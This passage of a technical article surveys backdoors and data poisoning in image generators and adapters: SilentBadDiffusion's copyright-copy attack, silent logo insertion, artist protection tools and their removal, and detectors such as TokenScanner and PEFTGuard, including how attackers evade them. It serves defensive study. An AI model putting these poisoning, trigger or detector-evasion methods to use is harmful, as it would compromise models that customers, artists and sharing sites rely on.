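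### Copies assembled from harmless pictures

Poisoned data can also make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture that is not in its training set. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, imagine an attacker who owns a picture's copyright and wants grounds to sue the company that trains the model. Their method, SilentBadDiffusion, divides the picture into visual elements, just under five on average, and puts each one into several new pictures with accurate captions. For a cartoon character, one picture might contain the ears and another the tail. A prompt that names all the elements then leads the trained model to put them back together.

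The researchers measured copying with SSCD, a model that detects copied images, and counted any score above 0.5 as a copy. For each setting, they ran 20 trials, each with a different target image. In one test, they kept the number of poisoned images at about 118 and increased the number of clean ones.

| Clean pictures | Triggered pictures that were copies | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25.17% | 2.34% |
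| 10,000 | 15.67% | 1.19% |
| 30,000 | 4.62% | 0.40% |
| 60,000 | 1.13% | 0.20% |

A success rate of 1.13% would be useless for advertising, but somebody who wants evidence for a lawsuit can generate hundreds of pictures and keep the best one. Ordinary users are unlikely to come across the copy, because they would have to describe all its elements in one prompt. The attack needs a minimum number of poisoned pictures. With 10,000 clean pictures, 36 poisoned ones still gave a success rate of 3.73%, but six never succeeded.

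In a smaller set of 842 pictures of Pokémon characters, the copying rate with Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 9.14% when 5% of the data was poisoned and 32.85% when 10% was. With version 1.1, poisoning 10% gave a rate of only 8.57%. Wang, Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are easier to attack. This is plausible, because better models are better at combining several elements. But the evidence comes from five closely related versions, and the attack was slightly less successful on version 1.5 than on 1.4.

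The attack also exploits the way many large datasets list web addresses instead of storing pictures, so each trainer downloads the pictures separately. If a domain expires, its new owner can put a different picture at the same address. A trainer can detect the change if the dataset includes a checksum for each original picture.

### What screening the pictures can find

A service can use CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption. A cat captioned "car" gets a low score, and *The Alignment Illusion* notes that such mismatched pairs are more likely to be caught. Attacks with accurate captions avoid this problem. In the Silent Branding data, the logo changed the caption score by only 0.008 on average. Jang and colleagues also pasted logos at random as a deliberately crude comparison, and these changed the score by only 0.010 to 0.015. The CLIP score mostly reflects whether the main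 content fits the caption, so a filter based on it would probably miss both kinds of logo.

People easily spotted the pasted logos but rarely the blended ones. Each participant saw 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures, one at a time, and knew that some might be manipulated. GPT-4o rejected the blended pictures about as often as it rejected the originals. The researchers had left out pictures in which the logo looked unrealistic, such as some of snowfields. The poisoned set was therefore more convincing than the editing program's average output, but a real attacker would discard the failures too.

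Checking several pictures at once works better. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o groups of images and asked about patterns across each group. GPT-4o could then find the repeated logo, and after finding one example, it recognised others more easily. They report only a few examples and no detection rate, and the method missed some poisoned pictures.

This check suits small jobs, such as the shop owner's 20 pictures, which fit on one screen. If a quarter of the images in a large dataset contain the logo, only about 26% of random groups of four will contain it at least twice. If only 5% of the images contain it, the figure falls to 1.4%, so the service would have to examine many groups. The shop owner's backpacks may all carry her own logo, so the service can't simply reject every repeated mark. It could display the mark and ask whether she wants the model to learn it.

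If she doesn't, she can remove the pictures or, perhaps, name the logo in their captions. Silent branding relies on captions that leave the logo out. Naming it gives the model a word to associate with the logo, which might keep the logo out of other pictures. Jang and colleagues did not test this remedy.

Searches for near-duplicates work well against direct copies but not against SilentBadDiffusion. In a test with 400 Pokémon pictures, the poisoned picture closest to the target had an average SSCD score of 0.4427, below the 0.5 threshold. The closest clean picture scored higher, at 0.4863, so a lower threshold would flag clean pictures first. In a ranking by similarity to the target, the highest-ranked poisoned picture came 18th on average. A reviewer who knew which work was at risk could check the top 20 or 30 by hand, but no service can do this for every protected picture.

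Once a copy has appeared, investigators can work backwards from it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CopyrightShield*, estimate how much each training picture contributed to a copied output. For each picture, they ask whether training on it moved the weights in a direction that makes the copy more likely:

$$\text{score}_i = \nabla_\theta f(x_i, x_0)^{\top}\, \Delta\theta_i$$

Here $x_0$ is the copied output, $x_i$ is a training picture and $\Delta\theta_i$ is the estimated change in the weights due to that picture. The function $f$ measures the similarity of the two images only in the region that contains the suspicious element, because most of a poisoned picture is harmless background.

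At the middle of their three thresholds, the method found 54% to 60% of the poisoned pictures, and 69% to 89% of the pictures it flagged were poisoned. It therefore misses too many for a complete clean-up. Wang, Shen and colleagues' results with fewer poisoned pictures suggest how much a partial clean-up would help. Removing 57% of their 118 poisoned pictures would leave 51, and by their measurements, a model trained on those 51 and 10,000 clean pictures would still produce copies about 6% of the time, down from 15.67% with all 118. This estimate assumes that the detector removes typical poisoned pictures. The rate would fall further if it mainly found the most influential ones.

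During retraining, Guo and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the model from memorising suspicious features. Together, the measures reduced copying by 56.7% on average. The method requires both the training data and an example of the copied output, so it is more useful for investigating a complaint than for screening an upload.

A service or customer can also train a second model on trusted pictures and compare the two. When Jang and colleagues gave a clean and a poisoned model the same prompt and starting noise, the pictures were nearly identical except for the logo, which made it much easier to see than in a single picture. The shop owner could train one model on her own 12 photographs and another on all 20, then look for anything that appears only in the second model's pictures. With so few photographs, the two models will also differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and the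 demonstration does not show how often a reviewer would spot the right difference.

### Artists who poison their own pictures

Some poisoned pictures on the web are meant to protect their creators. Artists can use tools such as Glaze and Nightshade to alter a picture in ways that people hardly notice but that interfere with training. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*, Glaze makes it harder for a model to extract the features of a style, while Nightshade makes it associate the style with unrelated concepts.

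Many tools of this kind turn the training objective upside down. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce its loss on a picture. The protective methods described in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* instead adjust the picture to increase the loss:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t(x+\delta), t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

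The change $\delta$ provides the protection, because a model trained on the altered picture has trouble learning the subject. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change faint.

*Nightshade* (2023) defends its tool as a way to make companies respect artists who opt out of training. Even a small number of protected pictures is meant to do enough damage to make scraping without permission risky. The paper also answers the objection that companies will learn to detect these pictures. If a company detects them and leaves them out of training, the artists get what they wanted, and the protection works as a "do-not-train" sign.

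This answer fails if the company can clean the pictures and use them anyway. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a system that does so. It identified pictures protected with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge, and then removed the protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains the procedure. A neural network ignores the content of the picture and reconstructs only the added pattern, $\hat\delta$. If the pattern contains enough information to count as more than a blank, the system flags the picture and subtracts the pattern:

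$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

LightShed works because the protective patterns are more regular than the pictures beneath them, and it can learn these patterns from publicly available examples. A new tool with a less regular pattern might resist it for a time. The Glaze team had already released version 2.1 in response to earlier removal methods, but *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results from a removal model trained on pictures protected with that version.

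Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, found that removing the protection no longer takes a specialised system, because general image-editing models can do it on request. Their eight case studies covered six kinds of protection, including marks meant to reveal when someone has used a picture for personalisation. The editing models did better than specialised removal methods in all four case studies that compared them. For Mist, an earlier tool against style imitation, participants in a user study also preferred the editing models' results to LightShed's.

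More capable editing models removed more of the protection. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design patterns that would withstand their own method, but the editing models still removed them. Artists can't update the protection on copies already on the web, while removal tools continue to improve. Protection may still deter careless scrapers, but an artist can't rely on it against someone who wants a particular style.

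The shop owner's service could use LightShed to find protected pictures among her eight web images. Cleaning them automatically would override the wishes of the people who made them. It would also probably leave a silently inserted logo in place, because the logo is part of the visible scene and not a faint pattern on top of it. The service would do better to remove the protected pictures from the job or ask her whether she has permission to use them.

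### When the trainer adds the trigger

The shop owner might use only her own photographs and still receive a model with a hidden trigger, because the service controls the training. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned to add a Nike logo when a prompt contains the word "boy". Benchmarks for image generators typically measure picture quality and how well the picture matches the prompt, and a good picture of a boy in a Nike shirt scores well on both.

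A customer who receives the weights can check them by scanning them, generating as many test pictures as her computer allows and giving the file to an outside expert. She can also be sure that the model she tested is the one she will use. If the base model is public, she can train her own version on the same photographs and compare the two. The comparison has to include prompts with possible triggers, because ordinary prompts may not reveal a backdoor.

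Testing is the only one of these options available to a customer who can only send prompts, and she pays for each picture. Generating eight pictures for every entry in Stable Diffusion's dictionary would cost her about $16,000, assuming four cents per picture. Some detectors need only prompts and images, so they suit her best.

Her results also apply only to the day of the test, because the service can later replace the model without changing its identifier. The service can also produce the same effect without a backdoor, for example by adding "with a Nike logo" to certain prompts before they reach the model. She can't tell the difference from the pictures alone. This may not matter much to her, since the unwanted logo is the same either way, but if the service edited the prompts, an investigator who later examines the weights would find nothing.

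A hosted service has more to lose than an anonymous account on a sharing site. It has a name, contracts and employees who might report misconduct. These constraints give good reason to expect fewer deliberate attacks by established companies, but they offer less protection against a single dishonest employee or an intruder. A signed record of the training could help show which data and program produced the model.

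### When the customer is the risk

A company can restrict what its model draws by leaving certain material out of the training data or by editing the weights to remove a concept. It can also filter prompts and finished pictures outside the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can undo those edits or teach the model what the original data lacked. The filters remain in place as long as the model stays on the company's servers.

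A model can be taught a missing concept with little material. Jang and colleagues chose six real logos that SDXL could not draw, then used ordinary personalisation to teach the model to draw them. A company that has removed a person, symbol or style from its model should therefore expect that a customer with suitable pictures can put it back.

Edits to the weights may not last either. The hidden patch in BadT2I survived unrelated training but not training that directly contradicted it. The same may be true of an edit that removes a concept, and a customer contradicts that edit by training the model on exactly what the company removed.

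The service should screen uploaded pictures for prohibited content. But SilentBadDiffusion shows that a model trained on a set of harmless pictures can produce a picture the service would have rejected, so the service should also check what the finished model produces.

The customer and the fine-tuning service have conflicting interests over access to the model's weights. The customer needs the weights to check whether the service added a trigger, but if she has them, she can run the model without the service's filters. A company that hosts the model itself keeps control of the output but deprives honest customers of the best evidence about what they bought. An independent auditor with access to the weights could reduce the conflict if both sides trusted the auditor.

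Sharing sites face a similar problem with the models their users train. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai has banned models designed to produce the likeness of real people, citing in part new regulations in the United States and Europe. This ban is relatively easy to enforce when a listing names the person, but much harder to enforce against an adapter that is advertised as a landscape style and produces a celebrity only in response to a secret key.

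### Training in one place and hosting in another

Black Forest Labs also lets customers train a model themselves and have the company host it. According to *Can I run or fine-tune FLUX.2 [klein] locally?* (2026), customers can download this model's weights and train it on their own hardware, unlike the company's hosted-only FLUX.2 models. They can then upload the resulting adapter and have the company generate pictures with it, a service that was in public beta in 2026.

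This puts the shop owner in a much better position than the earlier service did, because she controls the training and keeps the file, which she can scan and test at home. She can also compare pictures from the hosted version with pictures from her own copy. Small differences would not be suspicious, because the host by default stores the model's numbers at a lower precision, which slightly changes the results.

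The company now has to decide whether to trust an unknown file. Its upload form has fields for a name, the base model, the precision, an optional activation word and the adapter in safetensors format. This format stores numbers without program code, so it guards only against ordinary malware. Neither the upload instructions nor the earlier training guide mentions any screening of pictures or weights. Both are manuals for programmers, so the omission is weak evidence about what the company does internally.

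Black Forest Labs allows only one adapter per request, so a user cannot activate a matched pair of the kind described in *LoRango* by loading two separate files. Someone could still merge the pair before uploading it. Owners can also share an adapter with another organisation. The recipient gets an identifier and can generate pictures with the adapter, but the instructions describe no way to download the file. The recipient is then in the same position as the customer of a hosted training service, with no file to examine with a weight scan, although the owner has one.

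Renting computers is another way to keep control of the training. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes an example that trains a FLUX.2 [klein] adapter on the customer's images in 15 to 45 minutes and then uses it to generate pictures. The source code is public, so a customer can read the training program before running it, though she still has to trust Amazon's machines and the base model.

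## Scanning an adapter's weights

A person who downloads an adapter has all its weights but doesn't know which word, if any, would trigger a backdoor. Testing every word in the dictionary by generating pictures would take about nine days per adapter, and *What Lurks Within?* collected data on 100,200 LoRA adapters from Civitai alone. A weight scan can take only seconds because it does arithmetic on the matrices in the file instead of generating pictures.

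TokenScanner, which Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, has the most direct evidence of any scan for image adapters. The defender needs the adapter, its base model and tokenizer, and a collection of clean adapters for comparison, but does not need poisoned examples or a guess about the trigger or target.

### How repetition leaves a mark

TokenScanner relies on the strong response that a repeated trigger leaves in the cross-attention weights. How far the trigger stands out depends on $n$, the number of training examples that contain it. Let $\bar c$ be the part of the trigger's vector that all captions share, $e_i$ the part that varies with caption $i$, and $\delta_i$ the gradient, which shows how a change in the layer's output would affect the loss. With step size $\eta$, the total change to the weights is roughly

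$$\Delta W \approx -\eta \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\Big)\bar c^{\top} \;-\; \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i e_i^{\top}$$

The first term keeps growing as long as the gradients point in mostly the same direction. They should do so in a backdoor, because every poisoned example pulls the output towards the same target. If the varying parts were unrelated, going from 25 poisoned examples to 100 would quadruple the first term but only about double the second.

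To check this, Liu and Zhang took one case per attack, trained adapters with the trigger in different shares of the captions, and ranked the whole dictionary by each adapter's response. The true trigger generally moved closer to the top of the ranking as its share of the captions rose.

### Scoring every word

The scan places each of the 49,408 dictionary entries in four short phrases: "a photo of …", "a person with …", "an object near …" and "a landscape containing …". The base model's text encoder processes each phrase $p$, and the scan takes the vector $c_{w,p}$ at the position of the word $w$. It then applies the adapter's changes to the key and value matrices in each cross-attention layer $\ell$:

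$$S_{\text{denoiser}}(w) = \operatorname{median}_{p,\ell}\; \lVert \Delta W_K^{\ell}\, c_{w,p} \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta W_V^{\ell}\, c_{w,p} \rVert$$

The double bars denote the length of a vector. If, in a typical phrase and layer, the adapter shifts the key for "sportswear" by a vector of length 3 and the value by one of length 4, the word's score is 12. If the lengths for "table" are 1 and 1.5, its score is 1.5. Multiplying the lengths gives higher scores to words for which the adapter changes both where the word acts in the picture and what it contributes there. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so each word has 64 products. The score is their median, so that one odd phrase or layer doesn't determine it.

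If the adapter also changes the text encoder, the scan measures how far each word's vector moves:

$$S_{\text{encoder}}(w) = \operatorname{median}_{p}\; \lVert c'_{w,p} - c_{w,p} \rVert$$

Here $c'_{w,p}$ is the vector with the adapter loaded. This score suits MasqLoRA, which moves "cool" towards the vector of "cat".

A scan takes about 0.4 seconds for an adapter that changes only the denoiser and 3.4 seconds if the scan must include the text encoder, not counting the time to load the model and prepare the stored vectors. A program can reuse the base model's word vectors for every adapter, but it must run the whole dictionary through each altered text encoder.

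When Liu and Zhang scored words without the phrases, the scan caught only 58.57% of poisoned adapters. With one phrase, it caught 95.00% and wrongly flagged 8.21% of the clean ones. Using all four phrases instead of one raised detection by about one and a half percentage points and false alarms by nearly three. On a site where almost every file is clean, the extra false alarms outweigh the extra detections.

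### From word scores to a verdict

A high score isn't suspicious in itself, because an adapter trained on many pictures can have high scores throughout the dictionary. TokenScanner therefore asks how much of the response belongs to a few words. For the denoiser, it divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the twenty highest:

$$A_{\text{denoiser}} = \frac{\sum_{w \in \text{top } 5} S_{\text{denoiser}}(w)}{\sum_{w \in \text{top } 20} S_{\text{denoiser}}(w)}$$

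The ratio is 0.25 if all twenty words score the same and approaches 1 if the first five dominate. Two invented adapters show the difference:

| | Poisoned adapter | Clean adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest scores | 12, 9, 8, 6, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Next fifteen scores | 2 each | 2.5 each |
| Ratio | 40 / 70 = 0.57 | 15 / 52.5 = 0.29 |

For the text encoder, the adapter's score is the largest movement of any word. The two scores have different scales, so the scan converts each into a rank among clean reference adapters that change the same parts of the model. If 69 of 70 references score no higher than the poisoned adapter in the example, its rank is 69/70, or 0.99. If 21 of them score no higher than the clean adapter, its rank is 0.30. An adapter that changes both the denoiser and the text encoder gets the higher of its two ranks.

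The threshold is the 90th percentile of the references' own ranks, which is why the false positive rate is 10.95%. In the example, the threshold would be about 0.90, so the scan would flag the first adapter and pass the second.

Liu and Zhang's 200 references were 140 public adapters and 60 they trained themselves because few public adapters change only the text encoder. In a group of 60, only about six files lie above the threshold, so a few unusual files could shift the threshold noticeably.

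### What the scan caught and missed

The main test covered seven attack settings with 120 poisoned adapters each. The table combines the two Rickrolling settings, which had identical results.

| Attack | Part changed | Poisoned adapters flagged | Trigger ranked first | Trigger in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, hidden object | Both | 100% | 74.17% | 99.17% |
| MasqLoRA, style adapter | Both | 100% | 82.50% | 100% |
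| PoisonLoRA, common word | Denoiser | 95.83% | 82.50% | 98.33% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret key | Denoiser | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | 80.00% | 86.67% | 98.33% |
| Rickrolling, both versions | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All settings | | 96.55% | 89.40% | 99.40% |

VillanDiffusion, which adds its trigger to the end of an ordinary prompt, accounts for 24 of the 29 misses. Its adapters had much larger training sets than the public ones and scored higher overall. When Liu and Zhang used the single highest word score instead of the ratio, the scan caught all of them. They rejected this version because it partly measured the size of the training set, and it also raised the false positive rate to 12.38%.

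The word list is useful even when the verdict is wrong. The trigger was among the top five words in 98.33% of the VillanDiffusion adapters, although the scan flagged only 80% of them. For a trigger made of several tokens, finding any one of them counts as a success, so the 99.40% figure doesn't mean the scan recovers whole phrases. This limitation matters less because most fragments of a trigger also activated the backdoor, as did many neighbouring words. If the trigger is "fashion", "fashionable" may also score highly.

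A scanner could pass such a test just by recognising how the researchers train their adapters. To rule this out, Liu and Zhang trained 120 clean adapters for each applicable setting, using the same configuration but no backdoor, and the scan flagged none of them. They left the secret-key version of PoisonLoRA, which edits finished weights directly, out of this check.

The contrast with the 92 false alarms among 840 public adapters suggests that clean files made in a lab are too uniform to predict false alarms on a real site. Public adapters differ in subject, training set and captions, and many have a strong activation word. Liu and Zhang assumed popular public adapters were clean and don't report checking the flagged ones, so some of the 92 may contain undisclosed functions.

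The 96.55% may be slightly too high for another reason. The researchers tried using three, five and eight top words, and five did best, with three giving 92.62% and eight 94.64%. They fixed the thresholds in advance, but if they chose the number of words using the same test files, the scan would probably do a little worse on new files.

### Other generators and other triggers

Nearly all of these results come from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 family, which accounted for few of the adapters that Africa and colleagues surveyed. Liu and Zhang also ran a small test on two transformer-based generators, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, with two secret keys and two look-alike letters as triggers. At a false positive rate of 10%, the scan caught every adapter except those with the key "pass=9071".

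The scan failed because the key raised the scores of more than 900 related dictionary entries, while the ratio compares only the top five words with the top twenty. Suppose 900 words score 10 and all others score 1. The top five then sum to 50 and the top twenty to 200, which gives 0.25, the lowest possible value and the same as if every word had scored equally. With the top 1,000 words in the numerator and the top 4,000 in the denominator, the same example gives 9,100 / 12,100, or 0.75. Liu and Zhang made this change, and the scan then caught every adapter with that key.

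A defender wouldn't know in advance which setting a hidden trigger requires. Running the scan at several settings takes little compute, but each extra setting increases the chance of a false alarm unless the defender also raises the threshold. Defenders would also have to recalibrate the scan for FLUX, the most common base model in the same survey. FLUX processes text and image together in shared attention layers, so the text vectors change from layer to layer, and a scan can't feed the same word vector to all of them.

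The method also looks only for triggers in text. A scan that finds no suspicious word therefore doesn't rule out a trigger that is a second adapter, as with the matched pairs in *LoRango*, or a model that draws a logo without any trigger.

### From thousands of flags to a few suspects

For a site, the rarity of backdoors is a bigger problem than the missed files. If a share $\pi$ of adapters is poisoned, and the scanner has true positive rate $T$ and false positive rate $F$, the share of flags that are correct is

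$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

If 100 of 100,000 uploads are poisoned, the scan would correctly flag about 97 and wrongly flag about 10,900, so 0.9% of its flags would be correct. The stricter threshold that Liu and Zhang tested would correctly flag 84 and wrongly flag about 5,200, raising that share to 1.6%. For half the flags to be correct at the original detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, less than a hundredth of its current value.

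The list of candidate words is a better way to narrow the search. A site could generate eight pictures for each of the top five words, or 40 per flagged adapter, then generate them again from the same noise without the adapter. A reviewer would look for content that appears only with the adapter and that neither the word nor the listing explains. If the top word is the advertised activation word and produces the advertised character, there is no cause for concern.

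Generating the 40 pictures with the adapter loaded for each of the roughly 11,000 flagged files would take about ten days on one graphics card, at two seconds per picture. The comparison pictures would at most double that time, and the site could reuse them whenever the same words came up. Testing the entire dictionary on a single file would take almost as long.

Nobody has measured how accurate this second check would be. If it confirmed 90% of the real backdoors and wrongly confirmed 1% of the clean files, about 87 poisoned adapters and 109 clean ones would still be flagged, so 44% of the flags would be correct. A team could review these fewer than 200 files by hand. The error rate on clean files may be higher than 1% for a payload such as a Nike logo, because the base model sometimes draws one unprompted.

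A site could also skip the yes-or-no verdict and test the top five words of every adapter. With the same assumed accuracy, it would find two or three more poisoned files but add nearly 900 false alarms, and generating the pictures would take about 93 days on one graphics card. For someone checking a single download, five words to try are more useful than a verdict that is wrong for one clean adapter in nine.

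### Classifiers trained on poisoned adapters

A defender can train a neural network to recognise a backdoor without specifying in advance what one looks like. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) did this for language models in *PEFTGuard*. They made thousands of clean and poisoned adapters, computed $\Delta W$ for the attention matrices in every layer and stacked the results like the colour channels of an image. For one common model, the stack contains over a billion numbers. A convolutional layer condenses it, and further layers classify the adapter as clean or poisoned.

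PEFTGuard was 98% to 100% accurate when the training and test adapters contained the same kind of attack. When the attacks differed, its accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 combinations, where guessing would give 50%.

The detector was often better at ranking adapters than at classifying them as poisoned or clean. In one case, accuracy was 64% but the AUC was 0.965, so poisoned adapters nearly always scored higher than clean ones and the cut-off was in the wrong place. When Sun and colleagues combined classifiers trained on three attacks, accuracy on the fourth attack rose to between 90% and 95%.

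Chen and colleagues then tried PEFTGuard on image adapters. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 PoisonLoRA adapters and tested it on 50 of each, once with a target seen in training and once with unseen targets. The false alarm counts below are calculated from their accuracy and recall.

| Matrices examined | Accuracy, familiar target | Clean adapters flagged | Accuracy, unseen targets | Clean adapters flagged |
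|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 50% | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0 of 50 |
| Key | 84% | 16 of 50 | 78% | 22 of 50 |
| Value | 84% | 16 of 50 | 74% | 26 of 50 |
| Key and value | 76% | 24 of 50 | 62% | 38 of 50 |
| Query, key and value | 82% | 18 of 50 | 68% | 32 of 50 |

The classifier flagged nothing when it used only the query matrix. This makes sense for an image generator, where the prompt enters cross-attention only through the keys and values. In a language model, the queries also come from text, and Sun and colleagues reached 100% accuracy there with the query matrix alone.

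When the target was new, Chen and colleagues' detector still caught all 50 poisoned adapters in every row of their results except the first. Its accuracy fell in those rows only because it flagged more clean adapters. These results mostly don't support their conclusion that an attacker could probably evade the detector by choosing a new target. The lowest false positive rate in those rows was 32%, which would mean about 32,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 adapters. TokenScanner caught 95.83% and 100% of the two kinds of PoisonLoRA adapters at a far lower false positive rate, although the two studies used different files.

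Publishing a detector also helps attackers, who can train their own copy and adjust an adapter to get past it. Sun and colleagues tested this attack and argue that attackers must give up a lot to evade detection, because the strongest adjustments ruined the adapter. But in one milder test on a language model, about 65% of the altered adapters escaped detection, the backdoor still worked 79% of the time and normal accuracy didn't fall.

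### Spectral scans of language-model adapters

A cheaper approach reduces each matrix to a few summary numbers. Any $\Delta W$ can be broken down into independent directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, called singular values. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, "if this word, then that output", which might put most of an adapter's strength into one direction. One of their measures is

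$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

An adapter with strengths 9, 1, 1 and 1 has an $E$ of 0.75, and one with four equal strengths has an $E$ of 0.25. The other four measures are the largest strength, the overall size of the change, how evenly the strengths are spread, and whether a few entries of the matrix are unusually large. Five measures for each of four attention matrices give 20 numbers per adapter, and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns these into a score.

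The scan made no errors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three language-model families. This is a strong result, but the test was small. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 6%, or up to 6,000 false alarms on a site with 100,000 clean adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also had to train a separate detector for each family, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and they assume the attacker doesn't try to evade the scan.

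Such measures can fail on a model of a different size. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured the variation in the size of weight changes across an adapter's modules. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this measure perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the AUC fell to about 0.65.

The random starting point of training explains this. On the smaller model, poisoning shifted the measure by about four times its normal variation between clean adapters. On the larger one, the shift was only about a quarter of that variation. Lelle had only four clean adapters for the larger model, so the 0.65 is imprecise, but the poisoned and clean values clearly overlap. A test that measured the model's responses to a set of probe phrases worked on both sizes with the same thresholds. This also supports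 following a weight scan with a test of behaviour.

Spectral scans may not work as well on personalised image models as on language models, because legitimate activation words also leave a strong response. The concentration that reveals a backdoor in a language model may therefore be normal in a personalised image model. The results for language models are a reason to run the test on image adapters, but they can't replace it.

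### Asking what an adapter can draw

Auditors may be unable to test a suspect adapter by generating pictures, because it can be illegal to produce the images it was made for. Some therefore try to determine what an adapter has learned to depict without generating a picture or looking for a trigger.

*What Lurks Within?* tests for one named concept at a time, such as a particular celebrity, using about ten example pictures. The auditor adds noise to each picture and compares how well the model estimates that noise with and without the adapter:

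$$D_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{W'}(z_t, t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_{W}(z_t, t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2\right]$$

$W$ is the base model, $W'$ is the model with the adapter, and $y$ is a caption. If the error on pictures of a singer falls from 0.20 to 0.15 when the auditor loads the adapter, $D_t$ is −0.05, which suggests that the adapter has learned to draw that singer. For pictures of a stranger, the error might rise slightly, to 0.21.

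The auditor doesn't know the right activation word, and a wrong caption could distort the comparison. The prompt has most influence while the picture is still mostly noise, so for the noisier half of the process the method uses the base model's cross-attention weights and applies the adapter only to the other layers. It uses the whole adapter for the less noisy half. An outlier detector learns the usual pattern of errors from pictures of unrelated concepts, then checks whether the errors for the concept in question fit that pattern.

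The audit was right in 92% of cases on adapters that the researchers had trained for one celebrity or cartoon character each. It did no worse when the activation word was unrelated to the subject (94% for celebrities and 92% for cartoon characters). On 690 adapters from Civitai, accuracy ranged from 93% for film subjects to 97% for cartoons. Many of the mistakes involved closely related subjects, such as two characters from the same film.

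Checking one concept takes about eight minutes, or just under a minute once the auditor has computed the errors for the unrelated pictures. Even at the faster rate, checking 1,000 celebrities would take about 15 hours per adapter. The precision and recall on Civitai's celebrity adapters imply a false positive rate of about 5%, so each adapter would also produce around 50 false alarms. The audit works best when a complaint or a suspicious listing already names somebody.

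The audit would probably miss the cat in MasqLoRA's car adapter. The base model can already draw cats, and the backdoor only links the word "cool" to that ability, so the adapter doesn't need to improve it. The audit is better suited to finding a hidden subject that the base model couldn't draw. It also covers only one adapter at a time and isn't designed to withstand creators who try to evade it.

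Africa and colleagues read the content from the weights alone. If an adapter has learned one subject, its change to a layer is roughly

$$\Delta W x = \gamma\,(a^{\top}x)\,u$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $a$ is the cue that activates the change, $u$ is the direction the adapter adds to the output and $\gamma$ is its strength. TokenScanner searches for words that match $a$. Africa and colleagues instead extract $u$, which should stay much the same if someone picks a different trigger word or rescales the file. They join the directions from all the cross-attention layers and train a simple classifier on the result. This requires no graphics card.

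They tested the idea only on harmless stand-ins. The main one was the apparent age of people in ordinary synthetic portraits, and the scan distinguished the three age groups with an AUC of 0.993. On 957 adapters in seven subject categories, it reached 0.976. When they applied the age classifier to 627 adapters of unrelated subjects such as birds and textures, it made no confident age predictions, which is encouraging for a site that has to screen mostly harmless files.

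Hidden subjects were harder to identify. The AUC was 0.83 for 60 adapters in which age appeared only behind a trigger word, compared with 1.00 for 60 that learned it openly. Random scores would give this kind of AUC a value of 0.50, not the 0.33 that Africa and colleagues use as the chance level, so the margin over chance is smaller than they suggest. In a separate test without triggers, the scan could often detect faces that made up only 5% to 10% of an adapter's training pictures, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88.

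Each base model needs its own classifier, and the scan doesn't cover the text encoder, where Rickrolling and part of MasqLoRA operate. Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective ways to evade the scan but withheld the details.

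## Detecting triggers from prompts and images

Run-time detectors examine a model as it generates images. A weight scan can list suspicious words, but it doesn't show what the model draws when someone uses them. Before releasing a model, a sharing site can run test prompts through the detectors, including prompts with words from the scan. A company that hosts a model can also check each request as it arrives and block a bad image before the customer sees it.

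These detectors check one prompt at a time. With the prompt "a red car", an adapter that turns "a cool car" into a cat works like any other car adapter, so there is nothing to detect. A thousand clean results from ordinary prompts are therefore weak evidence that the adapter is safe. This is less of a problem for a host, because its detector is running when someone types the trigger. But the host's detector doesn't help against people who run an adapter with a secret key on their own computers.

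Replaying can fail even when the tester knows the trigger. Liu and Zhang tested each of 840 poisoned adapters with one prompt containing its real trigger, and each of 840 clean adapters with an ordinary prompt. NaviT2I, the better of the two run-time detectors they tried, flagged 73.1% of the poisoned adapters and 26.1% of the clean ones. Their weight scan caught more poisoned adapters, raised fewer false alarms, and didn't need to know the triggers. NaviT2I did worst on PoisonLoRA adapters with common-word triggers, flagging only two of 120. A site that tests candidate words should also check the generated images.

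### Attention maps

In a clean model, the cross-attention maps for "dog" and "beach" cover different areas of the picture. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed that a trigger can make the maps of all the tokens look alike, which they call the assimilation phenomenon. This makes sense if the backdoor replaces the whole picture, because every word then contributes to the same target. One of their two tests measures how far the maps have converged on a common shape, and the other examines the correlations between them.

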